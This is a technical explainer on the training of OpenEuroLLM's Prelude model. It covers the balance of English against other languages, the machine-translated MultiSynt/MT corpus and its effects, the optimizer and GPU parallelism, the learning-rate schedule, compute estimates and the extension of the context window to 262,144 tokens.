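For English, the consortium could rely on open-sci-ref, its family of small reference models from August 2025. *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke et al., 2025) lists the eight datasets used to train them: C4, the Pile, SlimPajama, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, the English part of HPLT 2.0 and Common Corpus. On the same 11 English tests, the models trained on Nemotron-CC and DCLM scored highest, and their lead grew with model size.

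After 1 trillion tokens, the largest model averaged 0.66 with Nemotron-CC, 0.57 with DCLM and 0.56 with FineWeb-Edu. The Nemotron-CC model matched SmolLM2-1.7B, a Hugging Face model of the same size trained with 11 times as much computation.

Most of Nemotron-CC's lead over DCLM, however, comes from two of the 11 tests. On MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on school and university subjects, the Nemotron-CC model got 50% right and the DCLM model 24%, about the same as guessing. On CommonsenseQA, which has five choices per question, the scores were 62% and 19%. Without these two tests, the Nemotron-CC model averages 0.68 and the DCLM model 0.65.

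Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the MMLU result to the rewritten pages in Nemotron-CC, many of which resemble instructions or exam questions. A model trained on them learns to handle multiple-choice questions, while the other models may have learned some of the same facts without being able to use them in that format. The same explanation probably holds for CommonsenseQA. Nemotron-CC is still the better choice on this evidence, but the averages overstate its lead. DCLM was ahead by 68% to 60% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which is a good reason to use both datasets.

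These experiments could not show what the rest of the mix should be, because all 11 tests were in English and none of the models was close to Prelude's size.

### How much English?

The simplest argument for an English-heavy mix is that English has far more good text. HPLT 3.0 has 16 trillion tokens of English, about 24 times as much as of Spanish, and the most carefully selected collections, such as DCLM and Nemotron-CC, exist only in English. Raising the share of the other languages would mean repeating more text, filtering pages less strictly or using more machine translation.

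The case also depends on transfer, in which a model uses in one language what it learned in another. Much of what a model learns from text, such as how photosynthesis works or how to solve an equation, doesn't depend on the language. If it has learned these things from English, it may need only enough Estonian to connect Estonian words with them.

Nezhurina and colleagues offer some evidence that a more even mix of languages can weaken a model's performance. EuroLLM-1.7B, a smaller relative of EuroLLM-9B, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, at least half of them English, with FineWeb-Edu as a core source. It averaged 0.52 on the 11 English tests. The researchers' own model of the same size, trained on FineWeb-Edu alone, averaged 0.56 with 1 trillion tokens and 0.55 with only 300 billion. They concluded that mixing languages can greatly reduce a model's ability to solve problems.

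But the two models are less alike than their names suggest. EuroLLM-1.7B has a much larger vocabulary, so its embedding tables take up more of its parameters. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a later model in the family, only 1.13 billion of EuroLLM-1.7B's parameters lie outside those tables, compared with 1.61 billion in the open-sci-ref model. Its training settings and other data also differed. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

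OpenEuroLLM (2025) also cited results on a version of MMLU translated into several languages, where EuroLLM-1.7B compared poorly with models trained on English even though its training data included the languages of the test. This is weaker evidence for transfer than it appears, because EuroLLM-1.7B got only 27% on the English original. It probably couldn't handle the format in any language, and its scores on the translated test may reflect that more than its command of Spanish or German.

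One argument against using so much English is that all languages share the same parameters. Every training step adjusts these mainly to predict English, mathematics and code better, so a language with 0.6% of the text has little influence on them. Transfer from English also can't supply knowledge missing from the English text. Details of Finnish tenancy law or Slovenian local history appear mostly in Finnish and Slovenian, and translating English web pages doesn't add them.

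Other European developers chose more even mixes. English makes up 50% or more of the training data for EuroLLM-1.7B. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) reports an English share of about 42% for Teuken-7B, a German-led model for the 24 official EU languages.

Because Prelude was trained on far more text overall, its 20% share for languages other than English gives it at least as much such text as EuroLLM-1.7B, which had at most 2 trillion tokens. It is unclear whether Prelude's additional 6 trillion tokens of English, mathematics and code helped its other languages through transfer or crowded them out.

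Answering it would require models that differ only in their language mix. OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) describes 38 single-language models, each trained on 100 billion tokens, that offer some useful comparisons. OpenEuroLLM doesn't appear to have published the results of its 2-billion-parameter runs on language proportions, so outsiders can't tell whether 20% was the best of several options or a compromise made for other reasons.

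Marin published comparable evidence for its own training mix. Its team sorted the text into 200 groups by topic and quality, and trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of them. The team then fitted a formula that predicts test scores from each group's share, used it to guide the final mix, and released the data from the small runs. Marin did not group the text by language, but the same method could be used to estimate how much scores in a language improve with each additional percentage point of that language in the mix.

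## Machine-translated text in the training data

For most of Prelude's languages, the largest open collection of training text is MultiSynt/MT, a corpus that the OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM projects made by machine-translating 155 million English documents. Small models trained on it scored higher on standard tests than models trained on native text. However, models learn idioms and local knowledge better from native text, and many of the standard tests are themselves translated from English.

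### The shortage of native text

HPLT 3.0, the web collection built by Oepen and colleagues, has about 1.0 billion tokens of Maltese and 1.1 billion of Irish, both official languages of the European Union. Prelude's training run processes a billion tokens in about 120 of its more than one million steps. MultiSynt/MT has 182 times as much Maltese as HPLT 3.0 and 153 times as much Irish.

| Language | Native text in HPLT 3.0 (billion tokens) | Translated text in MultiSynt/MT (billion tokens) | Translated text as a multiple of native |
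|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 1.0 | 178 | 182 |
| Irish | 1.1 | 167 | 153 |
| Basque | 3.2 | 128 | 40 |
| Icelandic | 6.1 | 152 | 25 |
| Latvian | 17 | 154 | 8.9 |
| Finnish | 74 | 140 | 1.9 |
| Czech | 126 | 128 | 1.0 |
| Polish | 270 | 127 | 0.5 |
| Spanish | 659 | 104 | 0.2 |

The third column varies little because every language has translations of the same documents. Much of the remaining variation comes from the tokenizer used for counting, which needs more tokens for some languages than for others. In 28 of the corpus's 36 languages, there is more translated text than native text in HPLT 3.0. (The 36 include both written forms of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk, but not English.)

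Even the native figures are probably too high. Kunz (2026) points out in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* that much web text is already machine-translated, especially in smaller languages. This text is hard to separate from human-written text in a crawl.

### How the corpus was made

The idea came from ellamind, the German company in the consortium, and Prompsit led the project. In May 2025, OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025) announced a grant of 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo for the project. The plan was to extend the methods behind Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's English collection, to other languages. According to the *MultiSynt* project page, half the computing time would go to rating existing text and comparing methods, and the other half to producing at least 1 trillion tokens.

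The MultiSynt team translated about 100 billion tokens from the part of Nemotron-CC rated as high quality, which mixes original and generated text. Su, Kong and colleagues report in *Nemotron-CC* that the whole collection has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which language models generated 1.9 trillion. One model therefore probably rewrote some of the documents in MultiSynt/MT in English before another translated them.

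To choose a translation system, the team asked one native speaker in each of seven languages to rate six systems on the same ten documents. The raters didn't know which system had produced which translation. They judged mainly fluency and took off points for missing, repeated or invented text. Tower+, a family of language models specialised in translation, came first in all seven languages. Every system got its lowest ratings in Czech and Finnish, whose words change form a great deal. Ten documents and one rater per language are enough to identify a clear winner, but they provide little evidence about the quality of the other 155 million translations.

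The 9-billion-parameter version of Tower+ translated the documents into 16 languages, and a 72-billion-parameter version also translated them into five of those. For all 36 languages, the team used OPUS-MT and HPLT-MT, much smaller translation-only programs with roughly 75 or 230 million parameters. These work on passages of up to 1,024 characters, which can cause mistakes. For example, the English word "it" may be *er*, *sie* or *es* in German, depending on the noun it refers to, which may be in an earlier passage.

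Twenty languages, including Maltese, Irish, Basque and Latvian, have only translations from the small programs. In the ratings for French, Italian and Spanish, OPUS-MT was clearly worse than the large language models. Most of the languages that depend heavily on translated text therefore get the weaker translations, although Icelandic is an exception.

Translating with Tower+ used far more electricity than translating with the small programs. The Tower+ translations took about 3.1 million GPU-hours and 1.38 million kilowatt-hours, which the team estimates caused 494 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. At the speeds the team reports, the published Tower+ text should have needed only about 850,000 GPU-hours, so the total probably includes trial runs and other overhead. Going by the team's figures for a single batch, the small programs used between 43,000 and 90,000 kilowatt-hours to produce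 more than twice as much text.

The resulting corpus contains about 4.8 trillion tokens, or 7.1 trillion counting all the alternative translations. The team released it under CC0, a licence that waives the makers' rights as far as possible. The corpus is less varied than its size suggests, because it repeats the same 100 billion tokens of content in 36 languages.

### The main experiment

Idahl and colleagues, who built the MultiSynt/MT corpus, tested it by training models with 2.15 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens in a single language. They trained some on MultiSynt/MT and others on HPLT 2.0, the predecessor of HPLT 3.0. They tested the models repeatedly during training and averaged the scores over five languages with at least a fair amount of native text.

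The models trained on translations reached the native models' final score after about 28 billion tokens, 72% fewer than the native models needed. After the full 100 billion, they scored about 15% higher in relative terms, so if the native models had averaged 40 points, the others would have averaged 46. *MultiSynt*, a project summary from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, gives a slightly larger reduction of 75%, apparently from an earlier analysis.

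The researchers trained only one model per variant. Two models trained on the same data can score differently because the initial parameters and the order of the texts are partly random. A 15% gap across five languages is unlikely to be pure chance, but the exact figure could easily change in a second run. All the models were also the same size, less than a quarter of Prelude's, so the advantage may be larger or smaller for Prelude.

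The bigger problem is that the two groups of models differed in how strictly their training data was filtered, as well as in translation. One group was trained on translations of carefully selected English pages, while the other was trained on native web text with much less strict filtering. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the English pages could explain the whole gain.

Results from English make this plausible. When Nezhurina and colleagues compared training datasets, without any translation, models trained on the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC consistently performed best.

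A fairer experiment would filter the native text as strictly as the English, or translate English text filtered as loosely as the native text. The team may already have the data for the second option. MultiSynt's Hugging Face page, *Synthetic data derived from finepdfs*, lists a dataset called MT-HPLT2c, which, judging by its name, contains translations of text from HPLT 2.0.

The cause may matter less to a developer than the alternatives. If the team had filtered native text in a smaller language as strictly as the English, only a small fraction would have remained. The realistic alternatives to 100 billion tokens translated from good text are a much smaller amount of good native text or a larger amount of native text of mixed quality.

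### What translation does to language

Translated text differs from native text even when a professional has translated it. Linguists call these differences translationese. The vocabulary is usually narrower, the sentences are simpler, and traces of the original language remain. For example, German speakers traditionally say that something "ergibt Sinn" (yields sense), but a translation from English may have "macht Sinn", a word-for-word copy of "makes sense". A model trained mostly on translations may learn these patterns as normal usage.

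Kunz measured the effect in the opposite direction, using FineTranslations, a Hugging Face dataset of web pages translated into English. She trained small English models (125 million parameters each) on text translated from 24 languages and compared them with a model trained on native English. The native text had about 836,000 different words per 100 megabytes, compared with 351,000 to 611,000 in the translations.

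None of the models trained on translations predicted native English as well as the native model. Kunz measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With a gigabyte of training text, the native model had a perplexity of 15.3 on ordinary web pages, and the best of the others, trained on translations from Swedish, scored 21.0. The native model had an advantage because its training text came from the same collection as the test pages. The gap was smaller on news articles from another source, where the native model scored 11.8 and the best of the others scored 13.3.

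Training on translated text affected grammar less. When Kunz gave the models pairs of sentences, one correct and one with a grammatical error, the native model preferred the correct one 75.4% of the time and the Swedish-based model 74.4%. Models based on languages less similar to English tended to do worse.

Translation quality strongly predicted perplexity, though not grammar. This is a reason to worry about the 20 languages for which MultiSynt/MT has only the small programs' output. Kunz also considers her results a best case, because machine translation into English is better than translation into smaller languages. But her models were tiny and trained on very little text, and a larger model also trained on native text may correct for much of the effect of poor translations.

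Hugging Face got a more favourable result from the same dataset. InfoQ (2026) reports that in the company's internal tests, models trained on FineTranslations performed about as well as models trained on FineWeb, Hugging Face's collection of native English web text. The two findings can both be true if translation preserves most of the information in a text but makes its language less natural.

### Norwegian idioms and quiz questions

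Text translated into Norwegian is likely to contain fewer Norwegian idioms than text written by Norwegians. For example, Norwegians who reluctantly accept something unpleasant "swallow camels" (*svelge kameler*), but where an English page says that someone "bit the bullet", even a good translator would often use a plain verb. Current systems also have trouble with idioms that are in the original. *From Words to Worlds* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for translating idioms, slang and culture-specific terms, reports that large language models often lose the meaning of these expressions, and that automatic quality scores miss many of the failures.

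Idahl and colleagues tested the effects of machine-translated training data in Norwegian. They trained four models in the same way, two on native text (HPLT 2.0 and HPLT 3.0) and two on translations (by Tower+ and OPUS-MT). They tested 11 checkpoints of each on NorEval, a collection of 24 human-created Norwegian datasets.

Both native models did better at completing idioms, and the gap stayed about the same throughout training. They also did better throughout on quiz questions from the Norwegian public broadcaster, NRK, that cover both Norwegian and general knowledge. The results were similar in both written forms of Norwegian. The native models also did better across NorEval as a whole.

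However, the translation-trained models moved ahead later in training on two of the tests, the Norwegian versions of CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, which are English tests of everyday reasoning and elementary science. The four models thus ranked differently depending on whether a test was originally written in Norwegian or English. The main experiment used mostly tests originally written in English, so it probably overstates how much translated text helps with a language as its speakers use it.

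### Fluency and multiple-choice tests

The standard tests also failed to distinguish good translations from worse ones. For Swedish, the researchers trained one model on translations from each of three systems, OPUS-MT and the two sizes of Tower+. The three models scored almost the same throughout training, although human raters had clearly preferred Tower+'s translations. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, so a model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones and never has to write a sentence.

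To test how well the models write, the researchers had each one continue 100 sentence openings in each of five languages (German, Spanish, Finnish, Italian and Swedish), such as the German for "The Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany guarantees". DeepSeek V3.1, a large Chinese language model, then compared the fluency of each continuation with one written by a model trained on native text. Models trained on Tower+ translations did better than those trained on OPUS-MT translations, which matched the human ratings of the translations themselves. The researchers checked the method on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the larger models won more often, as expected.

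By this measure, all the translation-trained models were at least as fluent as the native ones. But in 482 blind comparisons covering six languages, human readers more often preferred the native models' text in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translation-trained models' text only in Norwegian Bokmål. The samples are small, with 243 comparisons for Swedish but only 20 for Spanish, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rely on DeepSeek's ratings as evidence that translation does no harm to fluency, because a language model may miss phrasing that native speakers find slightly foreign, or even rate it higher.

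### Why translated tests can favour translated text

Several widely used multilingual tests are translations from English, including the reading test Belebele and the multilingual version of MMLU. Kunz notes that translated tests tend to be easier than native ones, which inflates scores. A model trained on translations from English may have a further advantage, because its training text covers the same subjects in the same style as the tests.

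Idahl and colleagues looked for this overlap with a nearest-neighbour analysis. A separate model converted every document and test question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they then found the 20 most similar documents in MultiSynt/MT and HPLT 2.0 combined. If the two collections are equally similar to the test questions, about 10 of the 20 should come from each.

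On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 16 of the 20 neighbours came from MultiSynt/MT. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, about 11 did, and native documents were in the majority in some languages. On all the other tests, MultiSynt/MT supplied more of the neighbours than native documents did in every language examined.

The analysis doesn't show that the overlap caused the higher scores. A collection with many clear explanations of science will be close to a science test and also a good source for learning science. The analysis also found that the tests concentrate on subjects that MultiSynt/MT covers well, so a high score on them is weaker evidence of how well a model knows other subjects.

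Leaked test questions seem to be a smaller problem. The team searched the English documents for word sequences from 32 tests and flagged 34,969 documents, about one in 4,400. A model trained on the English text without these documents scored no better or worse than one trained on all of it. However, the experiment used only five English tests and models with 0.6 billion parameters. The published corpus also still contains translations of the flagged documents.

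### What translated text can supply

Translated text can teach a model general knowledge, and the words to express it, in a language with little text of its own, but it isn't a reliable source of idioms, natural style or knowledge that English pages lack. The researchers recommend using it alongside native text, not as a replacement.

The experiments covered only languages with considerably more native text than the smallest ones, so how well this works for the smallest languages is still unknown. English is an official language in both Malta and Ireland, so English pages probably cover local life there better than they cover life in Latvia or Slovenia. Text translated from those pages would still lack the idiom and style of native Maltese or Irish.

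The main experiment also compared translated text with native text, whereas Prelude was trained on a combination of the two. The consortium's announcement doesn't give the proportions. MultiSynt has published two models closer to Prelude's case. Their names suggest that both have 2 billion parameters and were trained on 1 trillion tokens, one on a native mixture and the other on a mixture with Tower+ translations. The project's page gives no results for them.

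A follow-up project received 500,000 node-hours on the supercomputer MareNostrum 5 for the year starting in December 2025 (a node is a server, usually with several GPUs). According to EuroHPC JU, the team will use a model that rates documents to select better source text, and will generate more synthetic data in 40 languages. As synthetic text spreads online, future web crawls will pick it up, and developers may train new translation systems on the output of old ones. The team labelled MultiSynt/MT as synthetic in its metadata to make the text easier to filter out, but those labels can disappear when people copy the text elsewhere.

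## The training run and the longer context

OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude in about 1.19 million steps, each on 8.4 million tokens, using 1,024 GPUs. The whole run probably took around a million GPU-hours. The consortium trained the model on passages of 4,096 tokens and later extended the maximum length to about 256,000. A model derived from an early version of Prelude can find a short phrase in a text of that length, which is much easier than understanding the text.

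### One training step

At each step, the software loads 2,048 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 8,388,608 tokens in all. The network predicts every token from the ones before it in the same passage. The loss is the average error over all these predictions:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of predictions, and p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, xₜ. An untrained network gives all of its roughly 262,000 vocabulary entries about the same probability, so the loss starts at about ln 262,000, or 12.5.

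The software then computes the gradient, a list with one number for each of the 9.09 billion parameters. Each number is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole list in a single backward pass, whereas testing the parameters one at a time would take billions of runs of the model. The backward pass starts at the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the 36th to the first. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

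An unusual batch of text can produce a very large gradient and change the parameters too much, so the settings in OpenEuroLLM's model card include gradient clipping. The software squares all the numbers in the gradient, adds them up and takes the square root. If the result is above 1, the software divides every number in the gradient by that result, which shortens the gradient without changing its direction.

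The simplest way to update the parameters would be to subtract the gradient multiplied by a small number, the learning rate. Prelude's training used Adam, a method that also takes earlier gradients into account. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

m ← 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

v ← 0.95 × v + 0.05 × g²

The optimizer then subtracts η × m / (√v + 10⁻⁸) from the parameter, where η is the learning rate. During the first steps, it also corrects the averages m and v for having started at zero.

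Adam moves a parameter less when the gradients from successive batches conflict. If a parameter's gradient is 0.001 at every step, m and √v are both 0.001, so the parameter moves by exactly η each time. With a steady gradient of 0.00001, it moves by practically the same amount. But if the gradient alternates between 0.001 and −0.001, the values in m nearly cancel out, and the parameter moves only about a twentieth as far.

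The last part of the update is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. In the usual version of the method, Prelude's setting of 0.1 shrinks a parameter by 0.0035% per step at the highest learning rate. At that rate, a parameter with no gradient to counteract the decay would halve in about 20,000 steps.

### Dividing the work among 1,024 GPUs

Leonardo's GPU section has 3,456 nodes (servers), each with four Nvidia A100 GPUs, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026). Prelude's training used 256 of these nodes, about 7%.

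Each of Leonardo's GPUs has 64 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run the finished model but not to train it. Besides the parameters, training needs memory for the gradient, Adam's two averages and usually a more precise copy of the parameters. With the usual number formats, all of this takes 18 bytes per parameter, or about 164 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results of every layer.

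The software therefore splits each copy of the model over four GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. Each GPU holds a quarter of every large matrix. It computes 8 of the 32 heads in the attention step and 3,072 of the 12,288 intermediate numbers in the feed-forward network. Each GPU's output is only one part of a sum, so the four GPUs must exchange and add their results after both steps of every layer. With 36 layers, this takes 72 exchanges in the forward pass and about as many in the backward pass.

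Such frequent exchanges need a fast connection. Within a Leonardo node, Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs directly and carries about 100 gigabytes per second in each direction between any two. The InfiniBand network between nodes carries only 12.5 gigabytes per second per GPU. Each copy of the model has as many parts as a node has GPUs, so presumably each copy ran on one node and these exchanges stayed off the slower network.

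With four GPUs per copy, 1,024 GPUs hold 256 copies. The copies all begin a step with the same parameters, but each gets its own eight passages and processes them in two rounds of four. Even four passages take up a lot of memory, which is another drawback of the large vocabulary. They contain 16,384 tokens, and each token needs a score for every row of the output table, so there are 4.3 billion scores to compute.

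After the second round, the software averages the gradients of all 256 copies. It divides the update among the GPUs, so each one runs Adam on about 8.9 million parameters and sends the new values to the GPUs that need them. The machine as a whole then stores Adam's averages once instead of 256 times.

This last exchange runs over the InfiniBand network, which Leonardo's users share. The nodes are in groups of 180, so a job with 256 nodes has to send some of its data between groups. Each group also has a slight bottleneck within it, because ten nodes can together send 4,000 gigabits per second to their switch, but the switch can pass on only 3,600 to the rest of the group. Raffi and colleagues conclude from experiments on Leonardo and several other machines that speeds measured in isolation can be misleading, because a job's performance can change greatly with the location of its nodes and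 the other jobs on the network.

### Supervising the run

The training software sent the loss, the speed and other measurements to Weights & Biases, a web service for following training runs. Thomas van Osch of SURF, the Dutch computing centre, was one of the people monitoring them. The consortium calls him a "model babysitter" on its home page, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, where it also presents his account of the work. The account has chapters called "Babysitting the run" and "When loss turns upward". The second title suggests that the loss rose during at least one of the project's runs, but the account also covers the 32-billion-parameter model, so that run may not have been Prelude's.

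Problems of this kind are common. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on training the company's SmolLM3 model, mentions sudden jumps in the loss, faults in the data loader and a bug in the tensor parallelism. When the loss jumps and doesn't recover by itself, developers usually go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches just before the jump. A bug in the parallelism can be harder to notice, because the loss may keep falling, but more slowly than it should.

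Prelude's training run saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps, which limited how much work a crash could waste. A step probably took between two and four seconds, so checkpoints were roughly one and a half to two and a half hours apart. A crash just before a checkpoint would have wasted at most about 2,700 GPU-hours.

### The learning-rate schedule

The learning rate followed a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The table gives the schedule as a formula, where t is the step number, assuming the rate ends at zero.

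| Phase | Steps | Learning rate at step t | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | 0 to 4,000 | 0.00035 × t / 4,000 | 34 billion |
| Stable | 4,000 to 953,617 | 0.00035 | 8.0 trillion |
| Decay | 953,617 to 1,192,093 | 0.00035 × (1,192,093 − t) / 238,476 | 2.0 trillion |

At step 1,000, the learning rate is 0.0000875, a quarter of the peak. Halfway through the decay, it is 0.000175. These numbers come from the model card of July 2026, when the run was still under way. The consortium seems to have kept to the plan, since GeekRadar, citing the final card, reports that the rate fell over about the last two trillion tokens.

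The run starts with a warmup because the first gradients are large and Adam's averages are based on only a few batches. Full-size steps at that point could push the parameters into a region from which training recovers slowly or not at all.

The main alternative is a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve over almost the whole run. Developers then have to fix the length of the run in advance, because the rate is still high if they stop early, and they have to raise it again if they want to continue. With a stable phase, they can decide later when to begin the decay, and they can start several decays from the same checkpoint, for example to try different data.

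This flexibility doesn't seem to make the model worse. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. They searched for the best cosine schedule, then adjusted the learning rate of a warmup-stable-decay schedule until it reached an equal or lower loss on text kept out of training. Several of these researchers belong to OpenEuroLLM, and their models share Prelude's passage length, rotary base and decay over the last 20% of training, so Prelude's settings probably come from these small experiments.

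*EuroLLM-22B* describes a similar schedule, but its warmup takes up 10% of the first phase, compared with 0.3% of Prelude's run, and its peak learning rate is 0.00015, less than half of Prelude's. The rate then falls to a tenth of the peak over 400 billion tokens and reaches zero in a separate final phase.

### Why the loss falls during the decay

A simple example shows why a falling learning rate helps. Suppose a model has a single parameter x and its loss is x²/2, so the best value of x is zero. The true gradient is x, but each batch contains only a sample of the text, so the measured gradient is x plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. At every step, the software subtracts η times the measured gradient from x, where η is the learning rate.

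The parameter moves steadily towards zero while the true gradient outweighs the random errors. Close to zero, the errors dominate and the parameter jumps back and forth without getting any closer. The average loss then settles at about η/4, where η is the learning rate. It is 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at 0.01.

A low rate from the beginning would be slow, because the distance to zero halves only every 69 steps at a rate of 0.01, compared with every 7 steps at 0.1. It is faster to start at the high rate and then lower it. By then the parameter is already near the right place, and the loss falls quickly because the jumps become smaller.

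A real network has billions of parameters that affect each other, and its loss never gets near zero, but experiments show the same pattern. In 2024, the developers of MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models, reported that the loss dropped steeply once the learning rate began to decay. Nezhurina and colleagues' comparison with cosine schedules is indirect evidence, because their models trained at a constant rate for most of the run and still reached the loss of models whose rate had been falling almost from the start.

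The consortium published one Prelude checkpoint from before the annealing phase and one from after it. Comparing them shows the phase's total effect, but the lower learning rate may not be the only cause, because the data may also have changed. OpenEuroLLM said in its announcement that the data for this phase was still being prepared for release. The consortium would have had little reason to handle this data separately if it had kept the same mix, so it probably used a different one.

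Many developers change the data at this stage. Arcee AI's *Extending AFM-4.5B to 64k Context Length* describes a late stage of training in which the company mixed in selected mathematics, code and reasoning data. About half of the data was still general web text, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. A common argument for saving good text, which is scarce, until last is that little training follows that could overwrite its effect.

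Someone could separate the two causes for Prelude by rerunning the decay from the earlier checkpoint with the old data. A full rerun would take a fifth of the original computation, but a shorter decay might be enough for a first answer.

### How much computation the run took

The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four more. For Prelude, this gives 6 × 9.09 billion × 10 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP).

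The rule has two errors that partly cancel out. It counts the input embedding table, which adds almost no computation, and leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, which involve no parameters. Correcting both gives about 5.2 × 10²³, so the rule's estimate is about 5% too high. The total also matters because the EU's AI Act uses training computation as one criterion for classifying models.

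An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second (312 TFLOP/s) in the number format used for Prelude. Real training is slower because GPUs spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Nezhurina and colleagues reached between 157 and 201 TFLOP/s on machines with A100s, including Leonardo.

| Speed per GPU | Share of the maximum | GPU-hours for Prelude | Days on 1,024 GPUs |
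|---|---|---|---|
| 201 TFLOP/s | 64% | 750,000 | 31 |
| 157 TFLOP/s | 50% | 970,000 | 39 |
| 125 TFLOP/s | 40% | 1,210,000 | 49 |

Their models had at most 1.7 billion parameters. Prelude has more than five times as many and needed more communication between GPUs, so its speed could have been lower than theirs. The last row allows for that. Raffi and colleagues provide some support for such a figure. They found that ordinary training software on a node of LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer, took about 2.5 times as long as a benchmark that assumes the maximum computing speed. But LUMI has AMD chips, so the comparison is rough.

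The number of days is correct only if the run never stopped. Jobs on a public supercomputer have to wait for free nodes and during maintenance, so the run probably took longer. Prelude's final run was equivalent to roughly a tenth of the computing time that OpenEuroLLM received in December 2025, not counting failed attempts and earlier experiments.

### Over a thousand tokens per parameter

Prelude was trained on about 1,100 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study provides the best-known estimate of the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation, about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the computation used for Prelude would have achieved a lower loss with a 67-billion-parameter model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

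Such a model would probably predict text better than Prelude, but its parameters alone would take up about 135 gigabytes instead of 18. It would also need more than seven times as much computation for every token it processes. The Chinchilla rule leaves out these requirements, which last as long as people use the model. A developer who expects many users can save computation overall by making the model smaller and training it for longer. A small model also suits a project whose stated purpose is to give others something to adapt, because few universities or small companies can fine-tune a model with 67 billion parameters.

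The EuroLLM project used almost the same amount of computation as OpenEuroLLM to train a larger model on less text. *EuroLLM-22B* reports training a model with some 22 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 5.3 × 10²³ operations and 180 tokens per parameter.

Each additional trillion tokens helps less than the one before, and better data can greatly reduce the computation needed, as it did for the reference model that matched SmolLM2-1.7B. Prelude's training on 10 trillion tokens is therefore weak evidence of its quality by itself.

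### From 4,096 to 262,144 tokens

The main training run used passages of up to 4,096 tokens, so Prelude never had to connect two points further apart than that. Short passages save computation because the attention step compares each token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons per token grows with the length of the passage. At 4,096 tokens, these comparisons make up about 7% of Prelude's computation. At 262,144 tokens, they would make up over 80%, and the run would have taken more than five times as long.

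Prelude was first trained on passages of about 4,096 tokens and depends entirely on a later extension to handle longer ones. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, notes that some model families take this approach, while others begin with 8,192 tokens and so get some early practice with connections across longer text.

A model trained on shorter passages cannot simply be given longer texts, because its attention scores become unreliable. Rotary encoding represents the distance between tokens by turning 64 pairs of numbers at different speeds. In the main run, the 37 fastest pairs completed at least one full circle within a passage, so every possible angle occurred in training. The other 27 pairs did not complete a circle, so longer texts can turn them to angles that did not occur in training. The slowest pair turned by less than 3 degrees over a whole passage, but would turn by about 180 degrees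 over 262,144 tokens.

One remedy is to slow the pairs down. OpenEuroLLM's announcement doesn't name the method for Prelude, but an early version of the extended model has "theta64m" in its name and a rotary base of 64 million, instead of the 100,000 used in the main run. The higher base affects fast and slow pairs very differently.

| Pair | Tokens per full circle, base 100,000 | Tokens per full circle, base 64 million |
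|---|---|---|
| 1st (fastest) | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 33rd | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 64th (slowest) | 525,000 | 304 million |

With the higher base, the slowest pair turns by about 0.3 degrees over 262,144 tokens, well within its training range. Of the 27 slow pairs, 22 stay within their training range, and the other five go only partly beyond theirs. The fastest pair turns as before, so the model can still tell neighbouring words apart.

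The simplest alternative, linear interpolation, divides every position by the same number, here 64. All the angles then stay within the old range, but neighbouring tokens become hard to distinguish because their positions differ by only 1/64. Arcee AI lists several other methods that treat fast and slow pairs differently, including YaRN and LongRoPE. LongRoPE extended the context of *Llama Poro 2 Long Base*, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. A search program on 32 GPUs tried separate slowing factors for each of the 64 pairs and kept those that gave the best predictions on documents of at least 128,000 tokens.

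Raising the base also changes the angles at short distances. A gap of 100 tokens turns the 33rd pair by 18 degrees with the old base and by less than one degree with the new. Developers normally continue training on long texts after the change so that the network can adjust. Ordinary web pages are rarely long enough for this. FinePDFs, which includes reports and legal documents, would be the most obvious supply among Prelude's known sources, but the consortium didn't say in its announcement what text it used or how much.

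Prelude's new maximum context length is eight times the limit of about 32,000 tokens in *EuroLLM-22B*. Using the full length takes a lot of computation and memory, because all 36 layers compare each token with the entire text before it, and the cache for a full-length text takes up about 39 gigabytes. According to Ai2, only one layer in four of its own Olmo 3 covers the whole text, while the others compare each token only with those nearby.

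### Finding a phrase in a long text

The software accepts texts of up to 262,144 tokens, but the tests named in the announcement don't measure whether the model can use the information in a text that long. Belebele, for example, uses short reading passages.

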